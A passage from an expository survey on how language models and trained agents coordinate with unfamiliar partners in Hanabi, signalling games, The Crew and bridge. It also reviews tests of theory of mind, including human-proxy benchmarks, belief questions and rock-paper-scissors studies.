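A lack of conventions can't fully explain the language models' low scores, because a level 1 off-belief agent infers nothing from a hint beyond its literal content and still averages 20.92 points in two-player games. The language models must also have lost points in more basic ways, such as forgetting what players knew or playing cards that didn't fit. One model tried to play a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2, and gave as its reason that this would add three points.

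The models tested were already several months old when the paper came out, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

### Training on the recorded games

The researchers released records of the models' games and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from mid-2025. It has four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which makes it tiny next to the strongest models. Imitating moves by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by only about a point. Reinforcement learning helped much more, raising the average from 4.8 to 12.3 points with the Sherlock prompt and from 1.7 to 8.3 with the Mycroft prompt, Ramesh and colleagues reported in a conference presentation. The trained model played shuffles that weren't in its training data and finished within about three points of o4-mini.

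The reward for each move was the rating that o3 had given it while playing. The small model therefore learned to prefer moves that o3 had rated highly, but this may not have taught it anything about how a particular partner would respond. It also played only with copies of itself.

The model also improved at another cooperative game, in which ten copies each choose a number and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players learn only whether their total was too high or too low. After training, the model won about 72% of these games, up from 61%. The game tests whether players can adjust to a group, but it has no hints to interpret.

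### Teams of two different models

Ramesh and colleagues also tried one mixed team, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok-3-mini joined a team of o4-minis, the team scored about 1.7 points more than o4-minis alone.

Grok-3-mini held half the seats in teams of two and a fifth in teams of five, or about 32% on average across the four team sizes. If every seat mattered equally, it should have added 0.32 × 3.6, or about 1.2 points. Mixing the models therefore did not visibly hurt scores, whereas the self-play agents scored 23 points with copies of themselves and two or three with unfamiliar partners.

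This might mean that language models adapt well to each other, or that these two models used few conventions that could clash, and a single pairing isn't enough to tell which. Level 1 off-belief agents, for example, lose almost nothing when they play with agents from other training runs, even though they don't adapt to their partners.

In another experiment, the researchers asked one copy of Grok-3-mini to study the history of the game and infer what its teammates intended. It passed its conclusions to another copy, which chose the move. In two-player games the results were erratic, with one score of 23 and a few below 10. The researchers attributed this to the first copy's speculation and removed that copy from the two-player team.

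### When each model has its own natural convention

Hanabi requires memory and planning as well as an understanding of partners, which makes it hard to tell why a team failed. So in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models mainly in much simpler games. One was the cat-and-dog game used to illustrate off-belief learning. Alice can remove the barrier for a safe 5 points or use a light to signal to Bob which animal it is. If she uses the light, the team gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong.

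The researchers tested models in two roles. As a player, a model chose one move at a time. As a programmer, it wrote a program for both seats, Alice and Bob, before the game began, and the researchers paired one program's Alice with another's Bob. They told the models to aim for good scores with independently made partners, and warned those writing programs about incompatible conventions.

These models, all from late 2025, each wrote six programs for the cat and dog game. The programmers ignored the warning most of the time.

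| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

Six programs make only three separate pairs, so the middle column is very uncertain. The last column is clearer and shows that every model would have done better with strangers by removing the barrier.

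Many programs tried to find a code that a stranger would also find by putting the animals and the signals in order, then matching the first animal with the first signal. They put "cat" before "dog" because it comes first in the alphabet, but they disagreed about the order of the signals. Some put "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant the cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so it meant the dog. Hayler and colleagues point out that the alphabet is also an unreliable guide, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

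#### A signal with two meanings

The written reasoning from one game shows the same mistake in two players. Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob.

Gemini first noted that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code. It then suggested that an action usually stands for the first option, so turning on the light should mean the cat. It described removing the barrier for a guaranteed 5 points as very safe, but 10 points as much better. It concluded that there was no way to be sure and turned on the light.

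GPT-5.2 inferred that Alice had turned on the light to tell it which animal was there. It decided that a lit bulb naturally meant the dog, because the light was like an active warning. It guessed dog, and the team lost 10 points.

If *p* is the probability that Bob guesses correctly, the light is better than removing the barrier only if

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 5,

that is, if *p* is above 0.75. If neither code is more natural than the other, *p* is one half and the light is worth nothing on average. Gemini had noticed this symmetry and gambled anyway. Bob needs much less confidence. Once the light is on, guessing beats declining, which is worth 0.5 points, if *p* is above 0.525, so even a slight reason to prefer one meaning would justify a guess. Alice's decision was the more serious mistake.

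Hayler and colleagues attribute such failures partly to weak theory of mind, but acknowledge that the models may not have realized that no convention existed, which would lead to the same moves in this game.

#### Mixed pairs and newer models

In a later version of the test, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played five games in every combination of seats. The matched pairs averaged 4.5 points and the mixed pairs 2.9, a difference that could easily be chance with so few games. Neither average reached the 5 points available without any convention, though Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged exactly 5 as Alice with every partner.

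The study also included three models from mid-2026, the most recent in either paper. The researchers asked each one 100 times what it would do as Alice, and varied how much reasoning it did before answering. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model removed the barrier.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
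| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. The older GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, and two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always did. For GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the team's average from 3.23 points to 0.86, because the model more often came to assume that its partner shared a convention. General ability therefore doesn't predict performance in this game well. The newer models' results come only from this game and don't directly measure how well they play Hanabi.

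### A hint about 1s

Hayler and colleagues also had models play a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. The models scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that a specially trained agent averages, mostly because the partners assumed different conventions.

A common failure involved the Good Touch Principle, the H-Group's rule that players should hint only at cards the team will eventually play. The player receiving a hint assumed that their partner was following the rule when the partner wasn't.

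An invented position shows how this can lose a game. The red stack has reached 1, and the blue and green stacks are empty. Bob holds a red 1, which is now useless, and a blue 1, which the team needs. Alice tells him that both cards are 1s.

| Player | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Alice | Bob has a blue 1 that he can play. If I tell him about his 1s, he will know both ranks. One of them is useless, so he will wait for a colour hint before he chooses. |
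| Bob | Alice would point out a card only if the team could use it. Both of my 1s must therefore be playable, so I can start with either. |

If Bob picks at random, he has an even chance of playing the red 1, which loses the team its only life and ends the game with a score of zero.

Bob's reasoning would be sound in an H-Group game, where Alice would never have given this hint. He would have seen the danger if he had considered only the hint's literal content. If Alice holds no 1s, he knows that two of the eight 1s he can't see are red, so each 1 in his hand has a one in four chance of being useless. With one life left, he would probably have waited.

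Alice could have avoided the problem by pointing out Bob's blue card instead, as long as it was his only one. If he assumed that she wanted him to play it, he would have been right, and if he read the hint literally, at worst he would have waited. She only needed to know that he might follow either convention.

Knowing a convention is different from knowing how a partner uses it. Bob knows a human convention and applies it correctly, but he wrongly assumes that his partner follows it. A person who had just joined the H-Group's table could make the same mistake with a newcomer, so the group's members agree on their conventions before they start.

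### Where models do coordinate

Models did much better when the description of a game gave them a clue to what a partner would think. In the Hint–Guess game, one player knows which of her partner's cards is the target and hints at it by showing a card from her own hand. Usually she can show a similar card. In harder cases, the best hint looks nothing like the target, and her partner has to reason that if she had meant another card, she would have shown one more like it.

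Hayler and colleagues paired four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one another in this game. Every pair succeeded in three of the four kinds of position. In the fourth, which combined two kinds of inference, the pairs won 92% of games. The models usually gave the same hints as people, although each model gave only 12 of each kind.

The clues can also conflict. In another game, one lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever had a big red arrow. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-scoring lever, while all six written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow. Schelling's respondents might have understood either choice, but a team scores only if both players choose the same lever.

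Hayler and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a short set of instructions that independent developers could all give to their models. The instructions were to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace, a criterion very close to Lewis's condition that another regularity could have served instead. With these instructions, every pair in the later cat and dog test removed the barrier and scored 5 points, but scores in the small version of Hanabi didn't improve.

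The instructions also stopped models from forming conventions when they had time to. In a ten-round version of the signalling game, always using the safe option scores 50 points. Without the instructions, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8, because they could settle on a code and keep using it. With the instructions, all of them scored exactly 50. Off-belief learning has the same weakness, since it also ignores a code that partners have established during play.

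People did not play with the models in either study. The earlier experiments in which people and GPT-5 named tangrams suggest that a model that plays well with copies of itself may not play well with a human partner.

### The Crew

An informal, undated web project, *LLMs play the Crew*, tested eight OpenAI models in another cooperative card game, The Crew. The latest model was GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Four players hold ten cards each and take turns playing one card to each trick. They must follow the suit of the first card if they can, and the highest card of that suit wins unless someone plays a trump. In the missions tested, one player, the commander, had to win the trick containing a particular card. The players couldn't talk, but once per mission each could show a card and say that it was their highest, lowest or only card of its suit.

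Every model played each of ten missions ten times, with copies of itself in all four seats. GPT-5 won all the easy and medium missions and 73% of the hard ones. No other model did better than random play on the hard missions.

In the hardest cases, the commander's target was a low card, such as the green 1, and she had to wait to lead it until her teammates had got rid of their higher green cards. GPT-4o-mini led the target card on its first turn in 26 of 30 trials and lost immediately.

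Even GPT-5 once led the green 1 on purpose. It had correctly inferred from its teammates' messages that they held higher greens, but it concluded that the mission was impossible and that the team should fail quickly and restart. It overlooked that its teammates could discard those cards on other tricks. The project is small and used only matched teams, but this trial shows that a player can know what its partners hold without predicting how they could help.

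### What written reasons can show

Language models can write down why they made a move, so researchers can see where their reasoning went wrong, which a score doesn't show. In the cat and dog game, where the score was −10, GPT-5.2's explanation shows that it treated the light as a deliberate signal, as Bob did with Alice's hint about his red card, but then wrongly assumed that Alice shared its idea of a natural code.

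A model's reason for a move can also expose a more basic misunderstanding. Before its training, the small Qwen model considered telling its partner about a yellow 1, which was playable because all the stacks were empty. It rejected the hint as redundant, reasoning that its partner already knew the card "from their own hand", although Hanabi players can't see their own cards. It pointed out two 3s instead, neither of which could be played yet.

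But a written reason may not be what produced the move. After learning to imitate stronger models, the same model told its partner about her 1s in that position. The hint was excellent because she had two 1s and could play both. Yet the model wrote that the hint would point out only the yellow 1, when it also pointed out the white 1.

The answer format is one possible explanation. The model had to rate every legal move before it wrote its reason. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, it had already given the hint its highest rating when it began to explain. Ramesh and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4.1's mistakes to rating moves too early, and suggest having models reason first. They also found that models sometimes rated another move higher than the one they chose.

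In one trial from *LLMs play the Crew*, GPT-4.1-Nano's move contradicted its stated reasoning. Its teammate was about to win the card he needed with a green 7. The model held the green 4 and the green 8, and wrote that playing the 4 would let the teammate keep the trick. It then played the 8, which took the trick and lost the mission, and wrote that this would help the teammate win.

Hayler and colleagues argue that the reasons the models gave for their moves are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually decided. In three smaller models whose private reasoning is visible, they found that this reasoning closely matched the reasons given with each move. This is weak evidence, because both texts could be justifications for a choice the model made in some other way. It is more persuasive that Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think played much worse when the researchers switched off the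 private reasoning. The reasoning therefore affected their moves, although this doesn't show that any particular sentence in it did.

To test more directly how models think about their partners, Hayler and colleagues told the models that the other player was an identical copy and checked whether they played differently. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, then removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. The change suggests that it expected a copy to understand its signal. But Bob can't learn which animal Alice saw from a light that is on for both, even if he reasons exactly as she does.

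## Tests of whether a machine understands its teammates

A machine's stated reason for a move may be unrelated to what produced the move, so most tests of understanding look at behaviour. Researchers measure how well a machine plays with partners it has never played with before, how accurately it predicts what they will do, or how well it answers questions about what people believe. A machine can do well on most of these tests by using shortcuts, without understanding anyone, and the tests differ in which shortcuts they rule out.

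### Ten recorded games

When Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a challenge in 2019, they included a test of ad hoc teamwork. The tester prepares a pool of hand-coded or trained partners that the agent has never played with, then runs many trials with each.

1. The agent receives records of ten games that copies of the partner played together.
2. It plays one game with that partner, in a random seat.
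3. The tester wipes the agent's memory of the trial.

Each partner needs at least 1,000 trials, using at least 100 different sets of recordings. In games for three to five players, copies of the same partner fill all the other seats. Otherwise, partners unfamiliar with each other might fail to cooperate through no fault of the agent. Bard and colleagues chose recordings over ten practice games or no preparation because recordings let the agent watch the partner's conventions working as intended.

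Ten games contain few examples of the subtler conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, analysed 425 games from the website Hanab.live, in which people played about 21 cards per game. In about 4% of plays, the player had just received a hint about a different card, which is how a finesse-like move would appear in a two-player game. The share was about 2% in a second, higher-scoring set of games. Ten such games would therefore contain between four and eight examples, which is little data for a program that has to learn the habit from counts alone.

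None of the agents that Bard and colleagues tested in 2019 used recordings of their partners' games. Their very low scores with unfamiliar partners therefore show how badly their conventions clashed, but not how hard it is to learn a partner's conventions from ten games. The researchers also paired learning agents with SmartBot, which crashed because its partners made moves its programmer had assumed nobody would make. The teams still scored zero after some simple fixes.

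An agent may also pass a test by matching its partner to one of a list of policies it already knows. James Goodman's program, which won a Hanabi competition in 2018, used Bayes' rule to estimate which of several known policies its teammates were following. Bard and colleagues doubted that it would do as well with partners built from other rules.

The test therefore needs a pool of partners with different conventions, because an agent can pass by memorizing a convention that all the partners share. In the 2019 experiments, one learning method produced nearly the same strategy in every training run, so the researchers included only one of its agents. They recommend checking the pool by pairing its members with one another, since low scores would show that their conventions differ.

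Instead of using a pool, many researchers pair agents from separate runs of the same program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this is a fair substitute for pairing agents that different teams built by the same method. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a newer alternative to Hanabi, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded 11 versions that played badly even with their own copies. Among the rest, pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. The shortcut therefore seems reasonable for Other-Play in this game. It doesn't test how an agent plays with partners trained by another method, or with people.

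### Programs that stand in for people

Having people play 1,000 games with every new agent would be impractical, so for the 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built four human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. They started with clones trained on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab.live. The players in these games all used H-Group conventions, but they knew different parts of the system and mixed its techniques in their own ways.

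The clones were fragile. When playing with their own copies, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 66% and 76%. The researchers therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for abandoning human habits. The training minimizes

(1 − λ) × (loss from poor play) + λ*D*,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and

*D* = Σ *c*(*a*) ln(*c*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)).

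Here *c*(*a*) is the probability that the original clone makes move *a*, *p*(*a*) is the probability that the proxy makes it, and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the clone chooses equally often between two moves. If the proxy does the same, *D* is zero. If the proxy makes one of them 90% of the time, *D* is 0.51, and at 99% it is 1.61. The proxy can therefore lean towards the better move with a fairly small increase in *D*, but *D* grows without limit as the probability of the other move approaches zero.

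After this training, each of the four proxies lost all its lives in fewer than 0.5% of games with copies of itself. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21.

#### How human are the proxies?

Dizdarević and colleagues made three comparisons.

- **Play with the clones.** Teams of a proxy and a clone generally did much better than teams of clones, which suggests that the proxies had kept conventions the clones could follow.
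- **Prediction.** In games the proxies hadn't seen, the two-player proxies' favourite move matched the person's 63% of the time. The person's move was among their four favourites 95% of the time. The three-player proxies' favourite move matched in only 43% and 44% of cases.
- **Style of play.** The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about the cards they played.

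The style measures are weak evidence, because two players could hint equally often and mean different things. The prediction results are more informative, but they also show that self-play made the proxies slightly less like people. The two-player proxies matched people's moves three and eight percentage points less often than the clones they started from. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check is to have people play with the proxies, which none of these comparisons did.

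The proxies also represent one community, and an agent's success with a human proxy depends heavily on which humans the proxy imitates. A level 4 off-belief agent averages 21.04 points with the two-player proxies but 16.76 with Clone Bot, which learned from players on Board Game Arena.

#### Limited data and a single attempt

Entrants may train on only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The organizers keep the other records private and run the proxies on their own server, so nobody can tune an agent to them. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. In an optional second part, the agent predicts people's moves in games it hasn't seen. Its error is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the move the person made.

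The researchers' baselines included DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model, which played with and without a description of the H-Group's conventions. It played 100 games in each condition, while the other agents played 1,000. The two score columns show average points with the proxies, and the last column shows the prediction error for two-player games.

| Agent | Two players | Three players | Prediction error |
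|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested | 1.33 |
| Trained with a clone as its partner | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Trained with a varied population | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by regularized self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| Self-play only | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 | Not tested |
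| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 | 14.38 | Not tested |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |

The best two-player agent was trained with off-belief learning and used no human data. The post announcing the AH2AC2 challenge's leaderboard lists only these baselines, with no entries from other teams.

The clone was the best predictor of people's moves and the worst partner, while the agent trained with a clone was the second-best partner in two-player games and one of the worst predictors. This can happen because the baselines' predictions appear to be the probabilities with which they would make each move themselves, and an agent can be a good partner for people without playing like a person. The error measure also penalizes overconfidence. The error is 0.69 when an agent gives the person's move a probability of one half, but 13.8 when it gives that move a probability of one in a million, so an agent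 that is nearly always certain of its own choice scores very badly. The prediction task is therefore a better test of whether an agent resembles people than of whether it understands them.

An agent can do very well in the main test by statistical means if it has enough records of past games. The researchers trained another agent to play with a clone that had learned from their whole collection of games. It averaged 22.59 points with the two-player proxies, almost matching the 22.76 that the proxies average with each other. This score somewhat overstates the agent's ability, because the proxies also started as clones trained on those games, so the agent had practised with a partner much like the ones in the test. Entrants can't do this with the open games, which include fewer than 2,000 for two players. The open games are also unusually successful. None scored below 13 points, so an agent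 can't learn from them how people behave when a game is going badly.

Describing the conventions to DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled its two-player average but hardly changed its three-player average. Even with the description, the model couldn't reliably play by the conventions. Its team lost all its lives in at least half of the two-player games, so its median score in them was zero.

### Convention cards and the NooK match

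Bridge players list their bidding agreements on a convention card. In an online discussion of a 2022 match, a commenter proposed three milestones for bridge AI. The first is to read a standard convention card and play with or against the system it describes. The second is to decide which existing convention is best, and the third is to invent better ones.

The later milestones may be more impressive, but they require less understanding of other people. A machine could compare conventions, or invent a new one, by playing millions of deals with copies of itself, and no person would need to be able to follow the result.

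An agent that can read a convention card, which describes a partnership's bidding system in bridge, comes closer to understanding conventions than one that has memorized a single system. The bridge agent that Lockhart and colleagues built learned its system from a million recorded deals, so it couldn't have switched to another partner's system by reading about it. A tester could check for this ability by keeping the deals the same and changing the card. An opening bid of two diamonds may show a weak hand with long diamonds on one card and a weak hand with long hearts or spades on another. An agent that had memorized one system would interpret the bid the same way both times. Even an agent that read the card well would have to judge how its partner uses the system, because a card can't cover every hand.

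The match that prompted the discussion tested none of this. NooK, a program by the French company NukkAI, outscored eight bridge experts who played 100 deals each. NooK and the experts played only as declarer, the player who tries to make the contract after the auction. The declarer also plays the partner's cards, which lie face up on the table, so there is nobody to cooperate with. The auction and the contract were the same on every deal, so NooK didn't have to bid, and the bidding gave no useful information about the cards.

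Its opponents were always the same two bridge programs, which played very predictably, and NooK had trained against them. Knowing a defender's habits can be valuable. Suppose a declarer thinks either defender is equally likely to hold the missing king. The defender on the left could have played it but plays a low card. If this defender plays the king 30% of the time when she can, the probability that she has it falls to

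(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41.

A declarer who knows this habit should bet on the other defender. One who doesn't has to guess.

This is the same kind of inference as working out a hand from a partner's hints, and NooK may have been very good at it. But one early analysis of the match suggested that its advantage came partly from exploiting the programs' habits and consistent mistakes. The experts faced the same opponents but presumably had far less practice against them. The match therefore shows impressive skill in one part of bridge, but it doesn't show that NooK could read unfamiliar opponents, let alone work with a partner.

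### Questions about beliefs

Psychologists often test theory of mind by asking questions about a story. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires distinguishing what she believes from what is true.

Researchers have given language models many tests of this kind, with conflicting results. *FANToM* (2023) concluded from earlier work that models had not reached human level. *ToMBench* (2024) notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on false-belief tasks in some studies, but warns of a "Clever Hans" effect. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. A model could similarly answer correctly by using patterns in how the questions are written.

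Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make a deeper objection in *Position*, which would apply even if every answer were honest. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. A language model may be able to predict a partner without using the prediction when choosing what to do, whereas we usually assume that a person would use it.

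To show the difference, they had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same throw. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points a player falls short of the best possible reply to its partner. Over *T* rounds, the average regret is

(1/*T*) Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ),

where *r*ₜ is the player's score in round *t* and *r*\*ₜ is the score of the best reply. A player who throws at random averages 0 points against an opponent who always throws rock, while a player who always throws paper averages 1, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

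The researchers also asked for predictions of the opponent's next throw and calculated what the regret would have been if the player had acted on those predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
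| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 predicted its opponent's throws almost perfectly but played only slightly better than chance. Random throws are safe against an unknown opponent, but they make no sense against one who has thrown rock 50 times in a row. Llama-3 70B still played imperfectly, with a regret of 0.24 per round, even when the prompt included the opponent's actual next throw.

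The gap also appeared in a cooperative game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Mixtral predicted its partner correctly 97.3% of the time, but its regret was 2.06 points per round, although acting on its predictions would have reduced this to 0.22.

The DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model in the table, had the opposite problem. It adapted very well to opponents who always made the same throw, but predicted them badly when asked. It also did much worse in rock-paper-scissors when its opponent's throws depended on the previous round, with a regret of 0.91.

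All these models are old, so the figures don't show how large the gap is in current ones. The criticism of the tests doesn't depend on the figures, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the same criticism as a "knowing-doing gap". Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough for some purposes, such as advising a person who will make the decision. But a teammate has to act, so they want interactive tests that score prediction and play separately, and they suggest Hanabi.

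They also suggest checking whether a set of partners is worth using. The check takes the best reply to one partner and measures its regret against each partner in the set, which is how much worse it scores than the best reply to that partner. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best reply to an opponent who always throws rock. Its regret is 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, for an average of 1, so players have a strong reason to adapt. If the average were close to zero, one strategy would suit every partner and the test would reveal little. Bard and colleagues' advice to pair the members of a pool with one another serves much the same purpose.

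A good functional score doesn't show that a player understands its partner's reasons. The table-based learner did better than most of the language models, even though it doesn't represent why a partner throws rock. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by how well a player adapts, whether or not it represents anyone's mind.

Psychologists have also criticized existing tests. At a 2026 workshop described in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Geoff Bird of Oxford called for researchers to abandon inadequate ones. He argued that the core of theory of mind is generalizing a person's traits from one context to another. A test based on this view would measure whether an agent that has watched someone in one kind of situation can predict their behavior in a different kind.

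### What each test can separate

The table shows which abilities would be enough to pass each test, and whether passing would be evidence that an agent understands its partner's reasons.

| Test | Is skill with its own copies enough? | Is one memorized convention enough? | Is a good statistical predictor enough? | Evidence of grasping reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent uses it | None |
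| Ten recorded games, then play | No | Only if the pool shares it | Yes, if it can learn from ten games | Weak |
| Play with the 2025 human proxies | No | Yes, if it is close to the H-Group's | Yes, with enough records | Weak |
| Play by an unfamiliar convention card | No | No | Perhaps, if it can use the card | Some |
| The NooK match | No | Not tested | Yes, for those two opponents | None about partners |
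| Questions about beliefs | No | Not tested | Yes, or familiar patterns in the questions | Some, if the questions are new |
| Prediction and play, scored separately | No | No, if partners vary | Yes, if the agent acts on it | Weak |

A high score doesn't show how much partners read into each other's hints. Fukushima and Puphal measure this with the convention gap, which is how much less often plays fail than they would if players relied only on the literal content of hints. People on Hanab.live had a larger gap than level 5 off-belief agents, although the agents scored higher, averaging 24.16 points to the people's 18.52.

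Testers can rule out some memorized conventions by changing the game. In the cat and dog game, many models tried to match the first animal with the first signal. Hayler and colleagues made a harder signalling game in which Alice can't know which signal Bob will see when she presses a button, so an agreement about alphabetical or numerical order is useless. Ruling out a good statistical predictor is much harder, because a partner who behaves consistently gives it plenty to learn from.

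### Changing a partner's convention in mid-game

One possible solution is to change the partner's convention during a game and ask the agent for both predictions and moves. The two versions below are illustrations, not published tests.

The simple version uses the earlier game, in which an agent holds hand A or hand B and chooses between a risky play and a safe move. The partner hints red when the agent holds A and doesn't when it holds B, but 10% of the time she does the opposite by mistake. After each round, the agent finds out which hand it had. Halfway through the session, the partner secretly reverses her convention.

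Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that she has switched, and then sees her hint red for B. The probability that she has switched becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

A slip and a new convention are now equally likely, so the agent can learn nothing from her next hint and should make the safe move, which is worth half a point. If she again does the opposite of what her old convention requires, the probability that she has switched rises to 0.9. The next time she gives no red hint, the agent should be 82% sure that it holds A. The risky play gains a point with A and loses one with B, so it is then worth 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 points on average, more than the safe move.

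An agent with a memorized convention would keep expecting red hints for A. An agent that counted every past round equally would adapt, but after ten rounds of the old convention, it would need about ten rounds of the new one for the counts to balance. Another agent might predict the new hints correctly and still make the safe move every time, a failure that Riemer and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors.

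Passing this version would show that an agent can adapt, but not that it understands its partner's reasons, because she has no reason to switch. A better version would give her a reason that the agent could work out in advance.

One possible test is a three-player Hanabi game between the agent and two H-Group experts, Alice and Bob. Alice regularly uses advanced conventions. Halfway through, a newcomer who knows only the rules takes Bob's seat, and everyone is told so. Alice then gives simple hints whenever the newcomer has to understand them, but still gives advanced ones when only the agent has to. Before each of Alice's turns, the agent predicts how likely she is to make each possible move. The tester scores these predictions separately from the agent's own moves.

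The three-player games released for the 2025 challenge last about 58 turns on average, so Alice would have about ten turns left after the change and would probably give a hint on about half of them. An agent that had to learn her new habits from examples would see only about five hints before the game ended, but one that understood why she had used advanced hints with Bob could predict her first hint to the newcomer.

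In other games, another expert would replace Bob, and Alice would have no reason to change her hints. These games would reveal whether an agent had only learned to expect simple hints whenever a new player joins.

A designer could still train an agent on thousands of such replacements until it learned the pattern without considering anyone's reasons. The tester would therefore need to vary the reason for the change. Alice might simplify her hints because a teammate has just misread one, or because the team is down to its last life. The tester would also have to check that real players change their hints in these situations, since otherwise the agent would be learning behavior that real players don't show. Experienced players should take the test too, because if they can't predict Alice's first hint after the change, the test demands more than people need to cooperate with one another.
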